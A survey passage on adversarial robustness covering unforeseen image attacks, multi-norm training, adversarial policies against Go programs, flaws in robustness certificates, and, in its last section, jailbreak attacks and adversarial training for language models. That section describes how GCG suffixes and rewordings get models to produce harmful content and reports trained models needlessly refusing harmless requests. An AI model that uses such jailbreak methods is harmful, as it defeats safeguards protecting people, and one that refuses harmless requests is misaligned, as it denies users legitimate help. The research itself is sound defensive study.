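A developer can't list every attack in advance. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests networks against attacks not used in their training. Its six attacks are ℓ1 changes, warping, fog, snow, Gabor noise and changes to the compressed data of a JPEG file. For each attack, software searches for the most damaging version, such as the snowflakes most likely to cause a misclassification.

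Their score compares a network's accuracy with that of networks trained against the same attack, so 100 means equally good. These results are for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with colour values on the 0–255 scale:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Average score on the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
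| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Moderate ℓ∞ training tripled the average score on the unforeseen attacks. Raising the perturbation budget from 4 to 16 then improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the scores on ℓ2 and unforeseen attacks. A laboratory that tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen the worse network for most other purposes. ℓ2 training transferred better to other attacks than ℓ∞ training did.

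In a 2023 version of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues enlarged the benchmark to eight main attacks and tested newer networks on all of ImageNet. Human reviewers confirmed that the altered pictures still showed the same things. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average over all eight attacks and the results for five of them. "Colour bars" shifts the colours in each horizontal bar separately, and "shapes" lays coloured polygons over the picture.

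| Network and training | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 | Average of eight | Warping | Colour bars | Shapes | Pixelation | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 0.3 | 9.7 | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 23.8 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 9.7 | 30.2 |
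| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 39.1 | 21.4 | 16.1 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| DINOv2, ordinary | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 42.6 | 17.7 | 46.2 | 17.2 | 14.2 |

Adversarial training helped most against snow and hardly at all against the coloured shapes, which cover parts of the picture much as a sticker or patch would.

DINOv2, a large model that learned from unlabelled pictures, did best on average despite having no adversarial training, but it still got almost three quarters of the attacked pictures wrong. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network with ordinary training, failed on every picture under the ℓ∞ attack but nearly matched the adversarially trained ConvNeXt on the other attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that general progress in image recognition has brought some robustness to unforeseen attacks but little ℓp robustness.

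### Is ℓp robustness at least a minimum?

The best-known reply to these objections, from Carlini and colleagues, is that ℓp robustness is a minimum. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, likewise call it a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. They also argue that methods for ℓp balls are the basis for handling other changes. For example, rotated versions of a picture don't form a ball in pixel space, but a researcher can describe each rotation by its angle and limit that angle.

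ImageNet-UA supports the second argument by showing that the mathematics of ℓp balls is useful well beyond small pixel changes. Each attack in the 2023 version has adjustable settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes. The software limits these settings to an ℓp ball and searches it with PGD.

Evidence also suggests that the robustness itself transfers. With the same architecture, ℓ∞ training raised ResNet-50's average on the eight attacks from 1.6% to 10.0% and ConvNeXt-base's from 9.7% to 22.3%, though ConvNeXt-base's clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 76.1%. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues found that using 50 million generated images in ℓ∞ training raised accuracy on a similar set of unforeseen attacks from 41.5% to 51.5%, though the budget also changed from 8/255 to 4/255.

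The claim that ℓp robustness is a minimum requirement is harder to defend as a general rule. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails the ℓ∞ test completely, yet it resists warping better than any of the adversarially trained networks in the table. ℓp robustness is clearly necessary when an attacker can control individual pixel values, for example by uploading a file. But if the attacker can only put a sticker on a real object, the ℓ∞ test is a poor measure of the actual risk, and a network chosen for its ℓ∞ score may well be more vulnerable than the alternatives.

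### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that training a model to resist every likely attack can be impossible. They showed this for a problem that Tsipras and colleagues had used to study clean accuracy, where each input has one strong feature and many weak ones.

In the earlier example with 100 weak features, each averaging 0.3 for label 1, an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can use all of it to move the strong feature from 1 to −1, but using it on the weak features would lower their sum only from about 30 to 28. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker but fails against the ℓ1 attacker, and the reverse is true of one that uses the weak features.

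No other way of combining the features solves this problem. When the ℓ∞ attacker alters an input with label 1, the input's strong feature usually still points to 1, but its weak features now lean towards −1. When the ℓ1 attacker alters an input with label −1, the result has exactly the same statistics. The classifier can't distinguish these two cases, so its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

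Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar but slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes and rotations, in which the rotation hides the strong feature among the weak ones. Both proofs concern an artificial problem, and Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real data may not behave this way. The conflict seems milder in the table of CIFAR-10 results, where the ℓ1-trained network also resisted many ℓ∞ attacks.

### Training against several attacks at once

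There are three basic ways to include several attacks in training:

- The **average** method trains on the results of every attack.
- The **max** method runs every attack on each picture but trains only on the most damaging result.
- The **union** method, which *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced as multi steepest descent (MSD), combines the norms within one attack. At each step it tries a move for every norm and keeps the most damaging.

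The usual measure of success is *union accuracy*, the share of pictures a network classifies correctly under every one of the attacks. It can't exceed the accuracy under the most effective single attack.

Tramèr and Boneh note that the computing needed for the first two methods grows in proportion to the number of attacks. By the earlier count of passes, three ten-step attacks use 60 units, and updating the weights adds at least three. One iteration therefore needs about 21 times the computing of ordinary training, compared with 7.7 times for a single attack. Extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT) reduces the computing by training against only ℓ1 and ℓ∞, which tends to protect against ℓ2 as well.

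On CIFAR-10, the max method reached a union accuracy of 61.1% against ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and the average method reached 59.4%. Networks trained against only one of the attacks reached 53.1% (ℓ1) and 16.4% (ℓ∞). A single network that matched the accuracy of each of these networks on the attack it was trained against would have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%. For ℓ∞ combined with rotations, the max method reached 65.7%, and the corresponding limit was 71.0%. The max method was therefore about five points below the limit in both cases, a much smaller gap than the artificial problem might suggest. The networks classified all their attacked training pictures correctly, so some of the gap may come from too little training data.

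On MNIST digits, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 together worked much worse. The network seemed robust under gradient attacks, but attacks that don't use the gradient reduced its accuracy to about 50%, because training against a strong gradient attack had hidden the gradient. Most pixels in a digit are black, so the network had learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold. An ℓ∞ attacker can't raise a black pixel above the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can do this for a few pixels, but the gradient is zero until the threshold is crossed, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

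An attacker can also mix several kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh split one budget between a rotation and an ℓ∞ change, for example by using half of each. This lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on their CIFAR-10 network and from 83.8% to 62.6% on the matching MNIST network. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### Recent results for several norms

Newer methods try to avoid forcing every kind of robustness into one set of weights. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, train one network against ℓ1 and another against ℓ∞, then look for a curve between their weights along which every network is fairly robust:

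φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂

θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two finished networks, t runs from 0 to 1, and ω sets how the curve bends and is the only part that training changes. Networks near each end are best at resisting attacks in that end's norm, while some in between do better against ℓ2 attacks. Zhang and Wang choose several of these networks as "experts", copy only their most important layers into one network, and add small routers that pick an expert for each picture.

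An attacker could try to steer an image to the expert least able to handle it. Zhang and Wang therefore exclude any expert that does too badly against the norm it handles worst. Their network's union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ exceeded that of the strongest earlier method they tested by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

Comparing such results across papers is difficult. *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer network under two sets of budgets, but the ℓ∞ budget is 2/255 in one and 8/255 in the other, so even these two results measure quite different things. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" to mean the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy. A network with 70% accuracy under one attack and 50% under the other would score 60%, although its true union accuracy could be no higher than 50%.

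Training against several norms may also help with attacks outside all of them. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a network trained against several ℓp balls at once, using a method that learns which noise to add. They report that it was 51.1% accurate on their CIFAR-10 set of unforeseen attacks, compared with 21.4% for the best network trained against one norm. But elsewhere they list 45.8% for an ℓ2-trained network on the same test, so the real gain may be closer to five points.

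### Perceptual and learned threat models

If pixel distance is the wrong measure, one that follows human perception might be better. *Perceptual adversarial training* estimates how different two images look by comparing the activations they produce in an image classifier. During training, the attacker may make any change that keeps this estimate small, which can include a slight warp or a change of lighting that lies far outside the usual ℓp balls.

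On a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, this raised accuracy on the unforeseen attacks from 22.6% for the best ℓp-trained network to 26.2%. Adding a penalty for unstable high-level signals raised it to 29.5%. The gain is modest for a method designed for this problem.

A simpler change to the training data helped more on CIFAR-10, and it didn't require a better threat model. PixMix blends training pictures with complex patterns such as fractals. Alone, it gave 15.0% accuracy on the unforeseen attacks. Adding it to ℓ∞ training at 4/255 raised accuracy on those attacks from 37.3% to 45.1%, and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%.

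Mangal and colleagues argue that a learned similarity measure can't support a certificate. The measure is itself a neural network, so an attacker may be able to fool it along with the classifier. A picture that looks completely different to a person could then count as similar, or a nearly identical one could fall outside the allowed set. This is a strong objection to proofs based on such measures, but not to training with them, because researchers can still test the trained network against separately defined attacks, as Kaufmann and colleagues did.

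### Hardened Go programs and new attackers

In the board game Go, a defence has to deal with strategies instead of pixel changes. Players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. The best programs play far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat one of them, KataGo, by exploiting its poor judgement of groups that form a ring. This "cyclic" attacker is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several top programs without a computer's help.

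In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already built the first by adding positions from the cyclic attack to the program's training games. For the second, the team trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, they first trained it to beat the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against it. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that such programs normally use.

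The first two defences worked well against the attacks they were trained against. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker, and each defender in the nine rounds quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers, which could query the defended program but not see its weights. "Search" is how much the defended program looks ahead before each move, and 64 is enough for superhuman play. The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the defended program's, where Tseng and colleagues state it.

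| Defended program | New attacker | Attacker's wins | Search | Share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Non-cyclic "gift" attack | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 | – |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic attacker | 81% | 512 | under 5% |
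| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attacker | 78% | 65,536 | – |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other attackers in the table used variations of the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the programs evidently hadn't learned the general idea.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when that program's search was raised to 4,096 visits. Finding attacks that worked reliably at high levels of search also took more computing than it had against the original KataGo.

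Go should be easier to defend than image recognition, since the legal moves are few and playing well against attackers doesn't conflict with playing well in general. The comparison with PGD training is imperfect, though, because PGD produces new attacks for every batch of pictures, while a single new Go attacker can take hundreds of GPU-days. The defender in the nine-round experiment therefore met only a handful of strategies, and finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less computing, or letting the defended program keep learning while attackers probe it.

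## What does a robustness certificate actually promise?

Certified defences should end contests like the one in Go, where each repaired program lost to a new attacker. A certificate covers every change inside its ball, including changes that nobody has thought of yet. What it proves is narrow, though. For a network F, an input x, a norm and a radius ε, it proves that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

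With randomised smoothing, F is the smoothed classifier and the statement holds with a chosen probability. In either case, it applies to one network and one input. It doesn't guarantee that the predicted label is correct, or cover what happened to x before it reached the network.

### Stable but wrong

If a network confidently misclassifies a picture, a certificate guarantees only that it gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require software that already has the right answer.

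Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that certificates don't yet make models secure. Their extreme example is a smoothed classifier that gives the same class 75% of the votes whatever the input. The smoothing formula gives a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(0.75), or 0.67σ, so with σ = 0.5 every input gets a certified radius of 0.34. These certificates are all valid, and they even understate the classifier's robustness, since no change to the input alters the answer. But on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, the classifier would be right only 10% of the time.

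This example shows that the share of inputs certified is a useless measure, since it is 100% while certified accuracy would be only 10%. Researchers would notice the problem at once because they normally report certified accuracy. An operator would find it harder to notice, because new inputs arrive without labels and every one of them would get a certificate.

### Can an attacked input get a certificate?

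A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest one that the network classifies differently. Cullen, Montague and colleagues stress that this applies equally to untouched inputs and to successful attacks. A certificate for an untouched picture of a dog limits how close an adversarial example can be, but if an attacker has already altered the picture so that the network classifies it as a cat, the certificate may only limit how close the original picture is.

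Mangal and colleagues argue that if a system responds only when it can certify an input at radius ε, an attacker who can change the input by at most ε can make the system abstain but can't change its answer. A certificate for the altered input shows that every input within ε of it gets the same label, and that includes the original.

A similar argument covers larger changes. Suppose the original has a certified radius r, and the altered version gets a different label with a certified radius s. The two balls can't overlap, because an input in both would need two labels. The attacker must therefore make a change larger than r + s. If the original is certified to 0.5, a change of length 0.8 can't produce a different label certified to 0.3 or more.

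Cullen, Montague and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within ε, so the dispute is about whether an operator can rely on that limit.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed that attackers can exceed the certified radius without making the change to an image obvious. They looked for changes that were large in ℓ2 length but smooth, with similar values in all three colour channels, so that they resembled natural shading. The attack also aimed for a wrong answer that stayed the same under noise, so that it would receive a large certificate. The table gives the average certified radius under randomised smoothing.

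| Dataset | Noise σ | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger certified radii on average than the answers for unaltered pictures. An operator who took a large radius as a sign of safety would have trusted the attacked pictures more. On ImageNet, the attacked pictures had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels, although the attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes. All the certificates were still true, because the changes were larger than the certified radius.

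The two sides also disagree about what a missing certificate means. Cullen, Montague and colleagues consider it the only reliable information an operator can act on, since it suggests that the input may be close to a decision boundary. Mangal and colleagues say it guarantees nothing, and that an attacker can cause it on purpose to make the system less useful. A certificate may also be missing just because the bound was too loose.

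Much of this criticism concerns misreading. A user who takes "certified" to mean "correct" or "untouched" misunderstands the theorem, and clearer wording would help. Cullen, Montague and colleagues fear that such users will neglect other safeguards, which would make certificates "security theater". They support this mainly with an analogy rather than with cases of users misled by certificates. The analogy is to differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data whose guarantees can also become advertising.

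The size of the radius is a more serious weakness, and better wording can't fix it. Current certified radii are often too small to cover all the changes that people can't see, so an attacker has little reason to stay inside the ball.

### What an attacker can learn from a certificate

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, found that certificates can also help attackers, because an attacker who knows the certified radius needn't search inside it. On smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with σ = 0.5, their attack used this information to find adversarial perturbations with a median length of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD. It took about half a second per image, while PGD took over two seconds.

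On ImageNet at the same noise level, the medians were 1.14 and 2.05. However, each median covers only successful attacks, and the new attack succeeded on 63% of pictures, compared with 82% for PGD. The new attack may have failed on the harder pictures, which would make its median look better than it is.

These attacks found adversarial examples beyond the certified radius more efficiently, but none broke a certificate. Cullen, Liu and colleagues still advise operators to keep certificates secret, and the vote shares too, because anyone who knows the shares and σ can calculate the radius.

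Their experiments don't show how much secrecy would help, because the attacker in them can compute gradients through the model and so can usually compute the certificates too. Publishing certificates would most help an attacker who otherwise sees only the predicted class. Relying on secrecy also conflicts with the usual assumption of a white-box attacker.

### Does certification end the cycle of attack and repair?

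Mangal and colleagues defend certification against three objections: that robustness may not matter in practice, that ℓp balls are the wrong threat model, and that proofs add little to testing with attacks.

The first objection is that a classifier is usually one part of a larger system, which may work safely even if the classifier is easy to fool. One reply is that a network fooled by meaningless changes must be relying on the wrong features, and that larger models and more data haven't fixed this. There is also evidence from studies of vision-based control systems, where a more accurate classifier allowed stronger safety proofs for the whole system. Classifiers trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were robust. This is a correlation, so it only suggests that making a classifier more robust would make the system safer.

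Their answer to the second objection, that ℓp robustness is a minimum requirement, has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

Their case for the third is the strongest. A better attack can lower robust accuracy measured with attacks, as happened with k-winners-take-all, but it can't lower certified accuracy. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy against any attacker who stays within ε. The proof assumes that inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart and that the true label never changes within ε of an input. The second assumption isn't quite true for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked pictures that no longer matched their labels.

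The limit also applies to the average over all possible inputs, while researchers measure certified accuracy on a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, gives 95% confidence that a figure from 10,000 random test pictures is at most about 1.2 percentage points too high. With 100 pictures, that margin grows to about 12 points. Neither margin applies if the system's inputs differ from the test set, for example because the camera or the season has changed.

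Mangal and colleagues consider certification useful mainly for networks trained to be certified. They cite a small adversarially trained network on which the best verifiers took up to five minutes per picture and settled at most 80% of cases. For live systems they favour Lipschitz networks. They also cite Leino's 2023 proof that, when classes are well separated, an accurate, robust function exists whose Lipschitz certificate equals the exact distance to the decision boundary. Like the earlier proof by Yang and colleagues, this shows only that such a function exists. Approximating it with standard networks takes more capacity than robustness alone requires.

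So certification does end the cycle for attacks inside the ball, provided that the software computing the certificates is correct.

### When the program doesn't match the theorem

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found several errors in a published certifier for Lipschitz networks. To demonstrate one, they trained an ordinary MNIST digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last, which leaves its answers effectively unchanged.

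The certifier reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test digits were both correctly classified and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified digits.

The error was in the certifier's estimate of how much each layer can stretch a vector. The certifier repeatedly multiplied a vector by the weights and rescaled the result to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. With very small weights, the length can be far below 10⁻⁹, so the rescaled vector is much too short and the layer seems to stretch its input less than it does. The resulting Lipschitz constant is too small, which makes the certified radius too large.

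A second error made the certifier approve any input whose class scores were all equal, at any radius, although such an input lies on a decision boundary. A third problem was that rounding could reduce the computed Lipschitz constant of a network with extremely small weights to zero. The estimation method also approaches the true value from below, so even a correct implementation could stop too early and certify radii that are too large.

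Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks code against a mathematical specification. It calculates with exact fractions and approaches the Lipschitz constant from above. On robustly trained networks that nobody had tampered with, it gave almost the same results as the old program:

| Dataset | Radius | Certified by the old program | Certified by the verified program | Time to compute the Lipschitz bounds |
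|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.76% | 95.74% | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.42% | 46.12% | 19 hours |

These figures include certified wrong answers. Once the bounds are ready, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only simple networks without convolutions, and its CIFAR-10 network had just 57.7% clean accuracy. The close agreement suggests that the errors rarely matter for honestly trained networks, though they matter much more when someone downloads a supposedly robust network from a stranger.

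The verified program still assumes that the network calculates with exact numbers, whereas real networks round after every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed how an attacker who controls the weights can exploit this. Networks commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced 0.0625 apart near one million. Murray changed an MNIST network so that it added a million to every value in its last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but rounding blurs the small differences between class scores.

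The altered network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test digits. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same alteration on CIFAR-10 produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. When Murray searched around the certified test images of the unaltered networks, he found no false certificates at the usual radii, only at radii of about two millionths or less. Murray also built a certifier that allows for rounding in the network. It rejected every certificate known to be false and still took only milliseconds per input.

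The problem extends beyond Lipschitz methods. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect and exploit the order and precision of calculations on the machine running them. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A certificate therefore depends on the hardware and software that run the network, as well as on its weights.

### Different training runs, different certificates

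Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, studied how much certification results vary across otherwise identical networks trained with different random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, changing only the seed, and stopped each once it reached 99.4% accuracy. For each network, they then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test digits, with up to five minutes per digit. They repeated this with ten networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars.

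| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 to 0.0008 | 77.3% to 48.4% | 4.9 to 6.3 points |
| | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation in ordinary accuracy was only 0.06 points on MNIST and 0.2 on the Mars pictures. Le and Cao compared the variation in certified robustness with the gains claimed in 11 papers on the subject, including those that introduced SABR and LipNeXt. Each paper's largest claimed gain was between 2.0 and 9.9 points, less than both maximum standard deviations in certified robustness (28.9 and 11.8 points). None of the papers reported confidence intervals.

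The comparison is less damaging to the 11 papers than it looks. Le and Cao used ordinary training, while the papers mostly concern certified training, smoothing or Lipschitz networks, whose results may vary much less between seeds. Le and Cao's radii were also tiny compared with the 0.1 or 0.3 that researchers often use for MNIST. The average share certified fell by 59 points between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, so a seed that shifts a network's typical certifiable radius by only 0.001 can change that share by about 30 points. For the Mars pictures, the standard deviation of 11.8 was the highest of six, and the other five were smaller than several of the claimed gains.

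The study is still a good reason to ask for repeated training runs. AD-CERT leads other methods on CIFAR-10 by about half a point, so a standard deviation of even one point across seeds could change the ranking.

An operator might train several networks and keep the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao tested this by splitting the 100 inputs in half. On MNIST, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. On the Mars pictures, the correlation was as low as 0.31. But with only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.8.

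A certificate remains valid for the particular network and input it was computed for, but it doesn't carry over when an organisation retrains the network, even with the same code and data.

### Where a certificate is enough

A certificate is most useful when the possible error has a known limit and nobody is trying to exceed it. Suppose a small network uses readings from five gauges to decide whether to open a valve, and each gauge is accurate to within 1% of its range. With the readings scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.01 describes the possible measurement errors exactly. If the network's decision is certified for that ball, the network would have made the same decision from the true values. Engineers still have to check by other means that this decision is right, and the guarantee fails if a gauge breaks.

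Networks of this kind can be small enough to check with verifiers that are too slow for large image classifiers. Le and Cao cite studies that verified a network that monitors the condition of aircraft equipment and networks used in power systems. These are research studies, and public examples of deployed products that rely on robustness certificates are hard to find.

Some applications need only stability. Brau and colleagues describe software that imitates analogue audio circuits by repeating a calculation until the result settles. It is certain to settle if the calculation has a Lipschitz constant below 1, meaning that each repetition brings any two starting values closer together. An ordinary network can't guarantee this, but a Lipschitz network can have the limit built in. The guarantee concerns only whether the calculation settles, so the objection that a certified answer may be wrong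 doesn't apply here.

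## Do these defences work for large language models?

The defences described so far assume that an attacker can slightly change the numbers that make up an input. A large language model takes tokens as input, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. An attacker can swap one token for another but can't shift it by 0.007. There are also far too many combinations to try, since adding ten tokens from a list of 32,000 to a prompt allows about 10⁴⁵ possibilities.

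The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Replacing "detect" with "make" turns "How can I detect forged banknotes?" into a harmful request. Translating that harmful request into another language changes every token but leaves it just as harmful. So no small ball around a prompt separates harmless edits from harmful ones.

The goal also differs. An image classifier should keep the same label when someone alters the picture. For chatbots, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, describe the aim as a model that does not produce harmful content, whatever the prompt. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets the model to produce such content. When a language model is used as a classifier, for example to detect spam, the goal is still to keep the same label when someone alters the text. Much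 of the best-controlled evidence comes from such classifiers, because it is easy to tell whether an attack has changed a label.

### Searching for attack text during training

The most direct approach is to search for attack text during training and teach the model to refuse it. R2D2, a method from 2024, does this with the greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attack, which looks for a short string of tokens to add to a harmful request. The gradient gives only a rough guide to which tokens might help, so the search has to run the model on many candidates.

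Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, counted 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each attack that R2D2 computes. One weight update took 1,568 seconds on an A100 GPU, and at that rate R2D2's 2,000 updates would take 36 days.

The training loss has three parts:

−log P(refusal | attacked request) + log P(harmful answer | attacked request) − log P(good answer | ordinary request)

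The first two make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The third is included because models trained without it tend to refuse everything.

### Attacking the numbers inside the model

A language model turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, before processing it. Xhonneux and colleagues introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which keeps the same kind of loss but attacks the embeddings. The attack may move each embedding by 5% to 10% of the typical embedding length, and it takes ten gradient steps towards the harmful answer, much like PGD on an image. An update took 3.2 seconds, and the whole training needed at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2.

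Training against altered embeddings seems to help against text attacks, even though the embeddings generally match no real token and so can't be typed. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning without attacks, the model became no more robust. Across a few models, resistance to embedding attacks correlated almost perfectly with resistance to GCG, a text attack (r = 0.99). *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified transformer, in which a bound on the error under text attacks falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings.

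*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) attacks the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) perturbs the embeddings and three later layers, using 16 attack steps each time.

He and colleagues compared these methods on classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The last row shows their own version of LAT, which uses less computation by computing the attack on a stripped-down copy of the model.

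| Training | What the attack changes | Clean accuracy | GCG attacks that succeed | Trillion operations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 98% | 97% | – |
| R2D2 | Text | 100% | 58% | 3,750 |
| CAT | Embeddings | 98% | 8% | 185 |
| LAT | Activations | 95% | 2% | 167 |
| Cheaper LAT | Activations | 98% | 15% | 140 |

Attacking activations therefore took less compute and worked better here than searching for text, although R2D2 might improve with more training. On two smaller models, R2D2 and CAT were equally robust. On one of these models, LAT, which takes less compute, was oddly more vulnerable to random strings (38% success rate) than to GCG (26%).

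### What chatbots lose

For chatbots, the losses are mainly needless refusals. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) tests several training methods on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. CAPO is a relative of CAT that keeps the model close to its original behaviour and so needs no ordinary conversations to train on. MixAT combines embedding attacks with text attacks. WARDEN, the paper's own addition, gives more weight to the attacks the model currently handles worst. The table shows selected results in percent. The average covers plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people and two automated attacks, one of which is GCG. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

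| Model | Training | Attacks that succeed, average | GCG alone | MMLU score | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No defence | 85.0 | 87.5 | 54.4 | 100 |
| | CAT | 10.0 | 32.5 | 53.6 | 100 |
| | CAPO | 44.1 | 55.0 | 51.5 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | No defence | 85.6 | 77.5 | 59.1 | 100 |
| | CAPO + WARDEN | 12.1 | 5.0 | 56.5 | 47.5 |
| | MixAT + WARDEN | 0 | 0 | 57.4 | 100 |
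| Llama-3-8B | No defence | 5.0 | 10.0 | 64.9 | 100 |
| | CAT | 6.3 | 22.5 | 64.2 | 100 |
| | CAT + WARDEN | 0 | 0 | 63.6 | 65 |
| | MixAT + WARDEN | 1.3 | 5.0 | 63.5 | 100 |

Knowledge scores fell by three points at most, but two of these models refused a third or more of the harmless requests. CAT made Llama-3, which already had thorough safety training, slightly easier to attack. The best combinations did well on every measure. However, the tests used only 40 harmless requests and 40 harmful ones, so an attack that failed on all 40 harmful requests could still have a true success rate of about 7%.

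Standard benchmarks can miss needless refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that researchers usually run the MMLU benchmark without chat formatting, and a model may refuse far more often with it. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it treated harmful requests the same way. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had partly learned to refuse commands.

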